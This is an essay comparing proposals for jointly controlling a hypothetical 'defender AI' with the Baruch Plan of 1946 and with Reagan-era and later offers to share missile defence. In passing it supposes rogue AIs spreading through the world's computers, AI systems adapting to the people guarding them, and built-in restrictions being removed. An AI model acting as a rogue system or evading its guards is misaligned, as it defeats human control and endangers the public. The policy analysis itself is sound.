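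One such arrangement is an international monopoly, in which a single body would control something essential to building the most powerful AI, such as the supply of advanced chips. The American report behind the Baruch Plan proposed the same for nuclear materials in 1946. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a monopoly would need less intrusive inspections than a system that limits which models states may train. Under such limits, inspectors have to examine what each large computing centre is doing, whereas under a monopoly they only have to check that nobody outside the joint body has one. This would ease the conflict between openness and security that makes inspecting a defender difficult. The body might also get so far ahead that other countries stopped trying to catch up.

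The main danger is that a state or group of states could take over the monopoly and use it against everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest two safeguards. The major powers might each hold a key, so that the body could not start a training run without their consent. Or the body might keep its computers somewhere exposed, so that any major power could destroy them with an ordinary air strike. The second idea would give B a crude veto over a defender, but the strike would come too late if someone had already copied the weights. It would also leave everyone without protection from rogue AIs.

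Supporters of an AI monopoly can argue that it might lack the physical forces to dominate anyone, just as a scientific agency in charge of nuclear technology would have no means of delivering a warhead. This argument is less reassuring for defender AI, which needs only a network connection to reach its target.

Emery-Xu and colleagues considered it too early to choose, but thought the most feasible option was a club modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The major powers would keep their AI, agree on some rules for using it, and stop everyone else from getting it. Under such a club, A and B would each have a defender and smaller states would have none. This might keep reckless actors from getting defenders, but A and B would have as much reason to fear each other as before.

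### Newer and smaller proposals

Several proposals from late 2026 would require less of governments. Martin and Kelly want mutual restraint from the United States and China, which would not require them to run a common system. *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that in September experts from the two countries jointly proposed protections that build on the principle, endorsed by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2024, that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The report warns that an AI interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge what the other government was doing. A defender that followed a rogue AI into such a network could cause the same kind of scare.

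*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether states would accept the monitoring a larger agreement needs, but suggests that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if everything else fails. Each side benefits if the other's AI stays under control. For the same reason, the United States shared information during the Cold War about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A defender is much harder to share than these locks, which can only restrain their owner's weapons, because it can enter somebody else's computers.

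A disaster might make governments more ambitious. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, and Forethought published its plan partly so that leaders would have something to work from if opinion changed suddenly. But a crisis would be a very bad time to negotiate shared control of a defender. If a rogue AI were spreading through the world's computers, A would want to use its defender that day, before B's request for a seat on the council had been settled.

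## What was the Baruch Plan, and why did the Soviet Union refuse it?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to place its atomic industry under an international authority and, later, to give up its bombs. This offer is called the Baruch Plan, after the man who presented it. Few other cases come as close to a country proposing joint control of something it owned and its rival feared. The Soviet Union responded five days later with a very different plan, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

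The United States committed itself to international control in a joint declaration with Britain and Canada in November 1945, but it had no detailed scheme. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which handed the work to five consultants. They were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries, and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. They toured the atomic plants and worked on almost nothing else for seven weeks. They had expected only to list options but agreed on one plan, which Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

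### Owning the dangerous plants

The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, the obvious scheme, in which every country would promise not to build bombs and would let inspectors in. A reactor built for power also makes plutonium, and much of the work needed to make fuel is also needed to make a bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report estimates that a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Able scientists wouldn't want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research might not recognise a new way of making a bomb. Besides, a country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

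The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would itself own and run all the dangerous operations. It would mine and refine the uranium, operate the separation plants and plutonium reactors, and do any research on explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as work with research reactors and medical tracers.

This would make cheating much easier to recognise. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out what the ore is for, but if only the Authority may mine it, anyone else's mine is illegal. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called such a mine a "red light". The Authority's engineers would also be hard to fool, because they would be building and running the most advanced plants in the world.

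The Authority's plants would still be on some country's territory. In 1946 the main plants were all in the United States, and the consultants admitted that other countries had no protection except America's good intentions or secret programmes of their own. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". The Authority could not defend them, since any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. But if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs. Everyone would see the seizure, and the consultants thought the country responsible would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war, so the others would have time to arm.

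This protected each country's fallback position, but it did so by giving several countries the means to make bombs. If the plan had collapsed after ten years, five countries might have had an atomic industry, compared with only one if it had collapsed in 1946.

The plan also relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which never became the safeguard the consultants had hoped for. They thought the Authority could mix another isotope into the fuel so that countries could burn it in power stations but not easily use it in bombs, though they conceded that a country with enough skill and equipment could undo this. Other scientists attacked the idea at once, and in April the Department of State announced that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had gathered a group of the project's scientists to consider how much safety denaturing offered.

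### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode written for people thinking about AI. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, which the Authority would inspect or license. This weakened the red light, because inspectors would again find mines the Authority did not own and have to ask where the ore was going.

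His biggest change concerned punishment. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, the consultants had deliberately kept quiet about enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. But Baruch, in his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for any country that broke the agreement. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto a penalty. Baruch wanted them to lose that power in atomic matters. He calculated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or perhaps much sooner if it had prepared secretly, and he thought this left too little time for debate.

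Baruch also stated explicitly that once a system of control was working and the penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how. The consultants had been vaguer about timing, though hardly more generous. Their plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some point, and Acheson's committee emphasised that the United States would decide when.

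Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order on 19 June. Under his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and two committees under the Security Council would arrange exchanges of scientific information and oversee the ban. The permanent members would keep their veto. According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the Dutch diplomat Eelco van Kleffens was unimpressed and listed earlier weapons bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells.

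### Who was exposed at each step

Neither order was neutral. Each left one side to act first and hope that the other would follow.

| Step | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union would give up | Who would be worse off if the deal collapsed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks at the United Nations | Some theoretical knowledge | Very little | The United States, slightly |
| The Authority starts work and surveys the world's uranium | Most of its remaining scientific knowledge, and details of its ores | Details of its ores, and access to its territory | The Soviet Union |
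| The Authority takes over plants and builds new ones abroad | Its plants and industrial know-how | The freedom to build plants of its own | The Soviet Union at first, then neither |
| The Authority takes over work on explosives, and bombs go | Its bombs and their designs | Any remaining chance of a lawful bomb | Whichever side had been honest, if the other had hidden bombs |
| Under Gromyko's plan, bombs go within three months | Its bombs | A promise not to build any | The United States |

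Acheson's committee estimated that what the United States had to reveal in the talks might save another country as much as a year in a five-year bomb programme. It also seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build a bomb in five years, but the Soviet Union did it in four.

The Soviet Union would have been most vulnerable at the survey stage, when American officials would learn where its uranium was and could then abandon the plan with their own bombs and factories intact. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained to Truman at the time that the Soviet Union held only two cards, America's ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue with the plan.

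Baruch was not solely to blame for this. The consultants had also wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials, because it couldn't police anything else until it knew where the ore was. They also saw this order as an advantage for the United States. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report assures its American readers that the country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition.

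But openness carried some risk for the United States too. In January 1946 one group of American war planners assumed they had 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. In a frank exchange of information, Moscow would have learned that the American monopoly was much weaker than it looked.

By December the dispute over the order of the stages had become a dispute over who would decide when each stage was complete. Gromyko (1946), in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, sent Moscow the text that Baruch wanted the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to adopt, which gave that decision to the Commission itself. The Commission had 12 members, and ten of them would soon vote with the United States. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to rely on countries friendly to the United States to decide when the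 United States should disarm.

### The Soviet reasons

Gromyko attacked the plan mainly as a way of keeping the American monopoly. In February 1947 he told the UN Security Council that the proposals were one-sided and would delay a ban on atomic weapons indefinitely, because the ban would have to wait for an elaborate system of control (*Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He wanted the ban at once and said that work on control could continue afterwards. *Pravda* had already asked why the United States should be allowed to keep making bombs through most of the transition. In August 1946, Gromyko had said that no country had the right to insist on its own plan or none, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL* (1946).

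Another of his reasons was that the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection there. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice. Baruch made this worse by arguing that a simple majority should decide on penalties, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes.

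Inspectors also posed a military danger, because they would have found Soviet plants and mines that American bombers could then attack. This fear had some basis. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot published a book urging Washington to threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The generals held back partly because American intelligence knew so little about where those facilities were. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed their locations. Coe and Vaynman later modelled this trade-off between openness and security. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied both governments.

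Stalin also wanted a bomb. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In October 1946 Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved Molotov's suggestion of special inspection bodies under the Security Council.

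Holloway doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable, despite this apparent concession. Stalin wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticise Baruch's plan while offering a respectable alternative. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin well understood Truman would not give up his.

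### The American doubts

American officials had their own reasons for distrust. In early 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring that had stolen atomic secrets, and Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the deadline for their withdrawal. Stalin did see "scientific exchange" as a way to extract knowledge from the United States. Baruch told the Commission that nobody would trust a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, and Gromyko proposed little more than that. Under Gromyko's plan, only a Soviet court could have tried a Soviet official who built a bomb on Stalin's orders.

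Many of these officials also doubted that they needed a deal. The army was shrinking fast, and they saw the bomb as the only thing that could stop a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Groves and others thought the Soviet Union would need many years to build a bomb because its industry was too backward and its uranium too poor. If they had known how quickly Stalin's scientists were moving, they might have tried harder to negotiate international control, or pushed more strongly for war.

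By late December the two sides had effectively stopped negotiating. On the 27th the Soviet representative said he was taking no part in discussing the Commission's draft report, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946). The Commission then adopted the report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan went no further.

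### Was it the offer, or would any offer have failed?

Baruch certainly made some avoidable mistakes. He spent months fighting over the veto, although Wallace and Acheson could see that it hardly mattered. If a country broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others could go to war with it whether the Security Council approved or not. Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to back down. (A veto over a defender AI would matter much more, since it could stop the system from running at all.)

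A better negotiator might have dropped this demand and asked less of the Soviet Union at the start. It's harder to see how he could have solved the problem of order. He might have offered to destroy some bombs at each stage, so that both sides took risks together. But the Americans had so few bombs that even one or two would have been a large share of them, and a hidden Soviet plant would still have mattered just as much.

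Some historians doubt that the offer was honest. One whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite thinks Baruch designed it as obvious propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and, like the Soviet government, kept negotiating for show. But they also think the consultants sincerely believed in their plan. The Americans involved therefore differed in whether they meant the offer. Oppenheimer did, but Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee and signed the letter recommending the report, thought his country should keep the bomb until war was abolished.

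The Soviet Union also couldn't have determined from the offer whether the United States was sincere. Like the promises Fearon described, the early steps of the Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up so little that an insincere government could have offered them too.

The Carnegie Endowment (2005) attributes the refusal mainly to Stalin, who was building a bomb and would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have prevented it. They think clearer policymaking would not have saved the plan. It would have taken something like Stalin's death in 1945, rough military equality between the two countries, or far fewer disputes in Europe and Asia.

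This explanation seems the most convincing, largely because of the dates. Stalin had committed to building a bomb before the consultants met, and nothing in the cables suggests that he wavered. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome, and that historians have much less evidence about the Soviet side than about the American one. Gromyko's verdict also rests on what he remembered in old age about Stalin, who rarely explained himself.

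If the Baruch Plan would have failed anyway, its failure is weak evidence against joint control in general. It would show only that a lopsided offer failed with a rival determined to have the weapon. Nobody tried a balanced offer with a less determined rival, so we don't know how one would have fared.

### What carries over to defender AI

Sharing a defender AI raises almost the same problem of order. If state A offers to share its defender AI, it will probably want to search state B's data centres for secret projects before it gives up sole command. B would then have to disclose first, as the Soviet Union would have under the Baruch Plan, which is another reason for A to give B a working veto at the start.

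The consultants' argument for ownership also applies to AI. As with the AI monopoly that Emery-Xu and colleagues considered, inspection would be easier if only the joint body were allowed to run programs that break into computers. But suspicious activity by anyone else would be a much weaker warning sign than it would have been with uranium. Few people in 1946 had an innocent reason to dig for uranium or build a separation plant, while millions of people now use data centres for ordinary work and security companies have good reasons to write software that breaks into networks. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly note that governments could control the nuclear supply chain without much disruption to industry, whereas AI is already in use throughout the economy.

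Spreading the plants would work even less well for a defender AI. If the joint body ran copies of the defender in both A and B, and A seized the site on its own soil, B would still have its copy and would not fall behind. But A would have a working defender the same day, while a country that seized a reactor in 1946 would have needed months to turn the material inside into bombs. A might not even need to seize the site, because one of its engineers could copy the weights and leave the original running, which would give B no warning. The balance would survive, but the two rivals would each hold their own defender again.

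The consultants' hope for denatured fuel is a warning about treaty-following AI. Like the fuel, such an AI would be made safer by a built-in restriction, but the owner of this weapon might find a way to remove it.

Several other differences on Zaidi and Dafoe's list make AI the harder case. People had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while many find the dangers of AI abstract or fantastic. An AI system might also adapt to the people guarding it, which reactors and bombs can't do. Once a country can be sure of hitting back after an attack, more nuclear weapons add little. AI has no obvious point of that kind, so A and B might still race each other even if they leave a failed arrangement as equals.

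A few of the differences are more encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that today's great powers had less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and knew far more about each other. This is probably still true, despite some more recent quarrels between the United States and China. Few governments now oppose foreign inspectors on their soil as firmly as Stalin did.

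In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that they help in one respect, by drawing attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from a released model comes later, when others misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release.

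Her comparison also suggests a practical reason why the 1946 offer would be hard to repeat. Truman could offer to hand over the plants at Oak Ridge because his government owned them. Private companies develop most AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe emphasise, so a president who wanted to share a defender might first have to obtain it from a company.

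## Why did Soviet and Russian leaders doubt offers to share missile defence?

Ronald Reagan offered several times in the 1980s to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union. At his summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, he cited the 1946 Baruch Plan as evidence of American good faith. He said the United States could have dictated to the whole world after the war but didn't. Gorbachev, whose predecessors had seen the plan very differently, moved on to his next question. Later that afternoon, he told Reagan that he couldn't take the offer to share missile defences seriously.

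Russian leaders discussed shared missile defences with the West again in 1992 and after 2010, when relations were much better. Those talks failed too.

### The trouble with a shield

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on 23 March 1983, a research programme to find out whether the United States could shoot down ballistic missiles, partly with weapons based in space. White House talking points quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on Reykjavik describe the most promising designs as layered, attacking missiles at every stage from launch to final descent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences of this kind, so each deterred the other mainly by threatening to retaliate.

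Even a leaky shield would upset that balance, because it would help a country that strikes first much more than one that waits to be attacked. In an invented example, two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 150. If the other country strikes first with everything it has, 850 missiles get through and the shield hardly matters. But if the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 850 missiles on the ground, the other has only 150 left to fire back, and the shield can stop them all.

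Reagan admitted in his speech that defences paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy. Four days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plan a bid to disarm the Soviet Union in the face of the American nuclear threat.

Even if Moscow had been given an identical shield, whichever country struck first could have escaped retaliation, so both would have had more reason to act quickly in a crisis. Sharing could calm the rivalry only if both countries also gave up their missiles, which Reagan eventually proposed. The order in which they shared the shield and gave up the missiles then mattered as much as the order of steps had in 1946.

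### How the offer developed

Six days after his speech, Reagan told reporters that a future president could offer the Soviet Union the same defence, to prove that nobody needed missiles any more. He repeated the idea in a televised debate in October 1984. His opponent, Walter Mondale, replied that he sharply disagreed with sharing such advanced technology with the Soviet Union. Soviet officials could therefore see that Mondale probably wouldn't keep Reagan's promise if he won the election.

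At the Geneva summit in November 1985, Reagan also offered to open American laboratories to Soviet visitors. Gorbachev questioned Reagan's sincerity, since the United States didn't share its most advanced technology even with its allies. According to Blanton and Savranskaya's *Reykjavik*, Robert McFarlane, then the national security adviser, later wrote that Reagan had not realised his military and intelligence officials would never agree to open the laboratories.

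A month after Geneva, Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, proposed that the two countries jointly control missile defences in space. This came closer to joint control of a defender than anything Reagan said to Gorbachev, but Keyworth seems to have thought more about its politics than its engineering. A covering note reproduced in the State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization* shows that he and a colleague had left a paragraph on the technology of joint control out of an earlier paper because it would confuse the reader. Their basic point, the colleague wrote, was that "this is a political proposal".

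Officials from several agencies studied Keyworth's idea and rejected it. Poindexter gave Reagan their two main reasons in the summer of 1986, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*. Depending on the design, the Soviet Union might secretly get around the system or learn enough about it to develop countermeasures. Both worries carry over to a defender AI. If state B had enough access to be sure what the defender could do, it could probably also learn how to hide from it.

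The officials drew up criteria for judging other ways to share, from handing over research results to handing over whole technologies. A scheme had to show credibly that the United States was not seeking superiority. It also had to respect American limits on technology transfer, protect intelligence sources and leave the defence invulnerable to countermeasures. It is hard to think of a scheme that would have met all these criteria. Showing Soviet engineers more of the system would have reassured them more, but it would also have made the system easier for them to defeat. Poindexter told Reagan that the search would continue, including further study of shared control.

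Reagan himself gave his advisers simpler guidance that June. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, each side would continue its research and invite the other to watch its tests. Neither would deploy a defence until they had agreed to reduce their ballistic missiles. Once the tests showed that a system worked, its owner would share it, eventually with "all responsible nations".

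Reagan's letter to Gorbachev of 25 July 1986 was more cautious. It proposed that both sides limit themselves to research and testing for five years. After that, a side that wanted to deploy defences would have to propose a plan for sharing their benefits and abolishing ballistic missiles, and the two governments would have two years to negotiate it. If they failed to agree, either could deploy after six months' notice, so the United States was committing itself only to negotiate about sharing.

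### Reykjavik in two records

On the first afternoon at Reykjavik, 11 October, Reagan offered to sign a treaty at once committing the United States to share the benefits of its defences as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gorbachev answered that the United States wouldn't let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". He said that handing over the products of high technology would be a second American Revolution, and that it would not happen. Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get its benefits. Gorbachev replied that he didn't think the president knew what the project contained.

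Gorbachev did not repeat this complaint in the final session the next day, although writers often conflate the two meetings. By then the two leaders were close to agreeing to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years, halve their strategic weapons in the first five, and eliminate the rest by the end of 1996. They also discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons.

An American note-taker wrote the State Department's record, *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986), within days of the session. A Moscow journal published the Soviet record in 1993, and the US government's foreign press service, FBIS, translated it as *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks Part 4* (1993). The National Security Archive (2006), a research institute in Washington, published the two sets of records side by side and found small differences in wording and detail but no direct contradictions.

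The two records differ slightly on what Reagan offered. In the American record, he defends the right to deploy after ten years and says, "We will make it available to the Soviet side if it wants it." He seems to mean a working defence. In the Soviet record, he offers at the same point to share the results of the research, which could mean only written reports. Gorbachev was listening through an interpreter, so he may have heard a smaller offer than Reagan thought he was making.

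The records agree that Gorbachev then said nothing about the offer and asked Reagan to look again at the Soviet draft. The American drafts allowed either side to deploy defences after the ten years but did not mention sharing them, so if Gorbachev had signed, he would have had only Reagan's spoken promise to share.

| Date | What Reagan would share | When |
|---|---|---|
| March 1983 | The defence itself | Once it existed, if a later president chose to |
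| June 1986, in private | A working system | After both sides had watched successful tests |
| July 1986 | Benefits, under a plan still to be negotiated | Before deployment, unless the talks failed |
| 11 October 1986 | Benefits, under a treaty signed at once | As ballistic missiles were eliminated |
| 12 October 1986 | A defence, or the results of research | In connection with deployment after ten years |

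The summit broke down over where the United States could test SDI. Gorbachev insisted on keeping the work in laboratories for ten years. Reagan would accept only the limits in the ABM Treaty, which his government read more loosely. According to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a fool and an irresponsible leader if he let the Americans test in space while he was destroying his missiles. Reagan asked him to agree as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that he could understand being asked to buy more American grain as a favour, but not being asked to allow tests in space.

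### What was the promise worth?

Gorbachev's remark about milk factories was a fair description of American policy. The United States and its allies kept a common list of goods that their companies could not sell to the Soviet bloc, and it included many computers. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense, told reporters two days after the summit that tighter controls had made Soviet officials less certain of getting Western technology. He also left sharing out of his prepared summary of the American offer, which is preserved in the Reagan Library's *US-USSR Summit* file. (One technology did change hands at Reykjavik. Perle's colleagues had no photocopier for the all-night talks between experts, so they borrowed Soviet carbon paper.)

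Congress would probably not have approved the export of a missile defence system to the Soviet Union either. In 1987, after it became public that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviets machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

The delay made the promise even weaker. By the time the United States had a defence to share, the Soviet Union was supposed to have destroyed its strategic missiles, and with them much of its power to object if the United States decided not to share. Reagan would also leave office in January 1989, which added to the commitment problem because his successors would have to keep a promise that fell due in 1996 or later. Reagan himself said in the final session that the leaders of that time might find the system too costly and give it up. A treaty would have bound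 them more tightly than a spoken promise, but two thirds of the Senate would have had to approve it, and a later president could still have withdrawn.

Blanton and Savranskaya write that not one member of Reagan's own cabinet thought the United States could or would share SDI. A gleeful Soviet commentary from October 1986, translated in a collection held by DTIC, the Pentagon's technical library, reported that Poindexter had corrected Reagan. Poindexter had told a press conference that Reagan's promises did not mean giving the Soviet Union technical documentation on SDI. If so, the "benefits" Reagan wanted to share might have meant protection that the United States supplied and could withdraw.

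The American case for keeping a shield after the missiles were gone made this contradiction worse. Perle argued that the shield would protect the free world against Soviet cheating. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later agreed that the United States would need defences against any missiles the Soviet Union had hidden, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iceland Offer Seen Leaving U.S. Vulnerable*. But a shield meant to stop hidden Soviet missiles would be much less reliable if Soviet engineers had its designs. State A would face the same problem in sharing a defender AI that it wanted partly as insurance against a secret system in state B.

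### The case for taking Reagan seriously

Reagan was almost certainly sincere in offering to share missile defence. His guidance of June 1986 was secret, so he was not writing it to impress the public. In it he wrote that the Soviets "genuinely believe" the United States was seeking a first-strike advantage, and he proposed sharing to address that fear. The next day he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, much the same thing. Blanton and Savranskaya, who are sceptical of the offer itself, conclude that Reagan did not intend it as a bluff. They cite Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev, who noticed that after the summit Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan in his inner circle as he had before.

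The National Security Archive asks what would have happened if Gorbachev had simply "pocketed" the offer. The United States would have come under pressure to deliver. Its military and foreign policy establishment would have been opposed, while a large part of the public, especially in Europe, would have been in favour. Gorbachev might have gained something by asking Reagan to write the promise into the draft, which would have shown quickly how far the American government stood behind it. But the American draft as it stood didn't include the promise, so accepting it would have meant allowing tests in space without a written commitment to share in return.

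The offer to share may also have failed to address Gorbachev's objection to SDI. He told Reagan on 11 October that SDI was not a military worry, because the Soviet Union would respond in a different way. He also said that the Soviet Union did not intend to build a strategic defence of its own, so it had little to gain from an offer to share one. He repeatedly asked for a ban on testing weapons in space. A fortnight after the summit, he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union could accept tests in the air and at ground sites, "but not in space". When his foreign minister took this position to Vienna in November, the Americans refused to discuss it.

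Soviet officials wanted to keep weapons out of space for several reasons. Some feared that lasers in orbit could strike the ground, although the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov said at Reykjavik that this would be extremely difficult and not worth the cost. They also knew that the United States was ahead. The CIA paper *The Soviet Negotiating Position on SDI* found substantial evidence that Moscow had little confidence that it could compete with the United States in space-based defences over the next decade. The Soviet commentator Alexander Bovin said on Moscow radio that his country could find countermeasures but would rather not spend the money.

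Gorbachev therefore had good reason to doubt the promise, but it's not clear that a believable one would have saved the summit. His change of position on testing suggests that he cared more about what the Americans put into space than about whether they shared it with him. Similarly, if State A has a defender AI, State B may care much more about keeping it out of B's networks than about having its own system for breaking into A's.

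### Yeltsin's proposal

In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union broke up, the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, himself proposed that Russia and the United States jointly build and operate a global defence system in place of SDI. He repeated the idea at the United Nations two days later, saying that the system could use technology from Russia's weapons industry.

The moment was promising because President George H. W. Bush had already cut SDI down to a system meant to stop up to 200 warheads, launched by accident or by a smaller country. Russia had thousands, so a shield of that size threatened it much less. Russia also had skilled weapons engineers in need of work, and technology had begun to move from Russia to the United States, whereas Gorbachev had complained about transfers in the other direction. In 1992 the American missile defence organisation bought Russian nuclear reactors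 designed for use in space.

Bush and Yeltsin agreed in June 1992 to develop the concept of a Global Protection System with their allies and other interested countries. Dennis Ross, a senior American official, and Georgy Mamedov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, led talks on a joint early-warning centre, cooperation on defence technology, and the legal changes a common system would need. The legal changes were already contentious because the American government wanted to loosen the ABM Treaty to allow larger defences, while many Russians valued the treaty as protection for their remaining missiles. The two governments never settled who would command the interceptors.

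Bush lost the election that November. Bill Clinton's administration wanted to preserve the ABM Treaty and concentrate on defences against shorter-range missiles. In May 1993 his defence secretary, Les Aspin, announced the end of the "Star Wars" era, and the talks on a global system lapsed.

### NATO and Russia after Lisbon

The next serious attempt began in November 2010, at a summit in Lisbon. The United States had left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and was planning to station interceptors in Europe, on ships and later in Romania and Poland, mainly to stop missiles from Iran. At Lisbon, NATO's members agreed to defend their European territory against missiles as an alliance, and agreed with Russia to study how the two sides could cooperate on this. Relations were fairly good. That April, Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, had signed New START, a treaty to reduce their countries'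 strategic nuclear weapons.

Medvedev proposed dividing missile defence by sector. Russia would shoot down missiles that crossed its sector on the way to NATO countries, and NATO would do the same for missiles heading to Russia. Each side would then have depended on the other to fire in time. NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, refused to hand the defence of NATO territory to a non-member. Alliance members Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had particular reason to object, because the Soviet Union had annexed them in 1940 and their governments did not want to rely on Moscow to protect them.

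NATO instead proposed two separate systems that would exchange information, with joint centres for combining radar data and planning operations. Each side would keep command of its own interceptors. This was much easier for NATO to accept, but while Russia would have seen more of NATO's system, it would have had no way to stop NATO from using or expanding it.

Moscow therefore asked for a legally binding guarantee that the system would not be directed against its strategic missiles. It also wanted technical limits, such as on the number, speed and location of the interceptors, so that it could check the guarantee itself. American officials said the planned interceptors couldn't catch Russia's long-range missiles and offered a political statement to that effect. A treaty would have needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and Obama had just won the Senate's approval for New START partly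 by assuring senators that New START would not limit missile defence.

In March 2013 the United States cancelled the last phase of the European plan, which included the faster interceptors that had worried Moscow most. Russian officials still wanted the guarantee. One possible reason is that Washington had cancelled the interceptors for its own reasons, was under no obligation to Russia, and could bring them back. Another is that Moscow mainly objected to American bases so close to its borders, and used the technical argument because it sounded more reasonable. Probably both played a part. The talks had already stalled when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and NATO then suspended practical cooperation.

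Russian officials later also complained about the site in Romania, whose launchers are closely related to those on American warships that can fire cruise missiles as well as interceptors. Washington replied that the land version lacked the software and other equipment needed to fire offensive missiles. But satellites cannot see software, and its owner can change it without moving any equipment. The same would be true of almost every difference between a protective defender AI and an offensive one.

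### What better relations didn't fix

The later talks suggest that the Cold War was only part of the reason sharing failed. When Reagan made his offer, Gorbachev was dealing with a government that restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union and whose officials privately dismissed the president's promise. A friendlier government that meant what it said might have done better.

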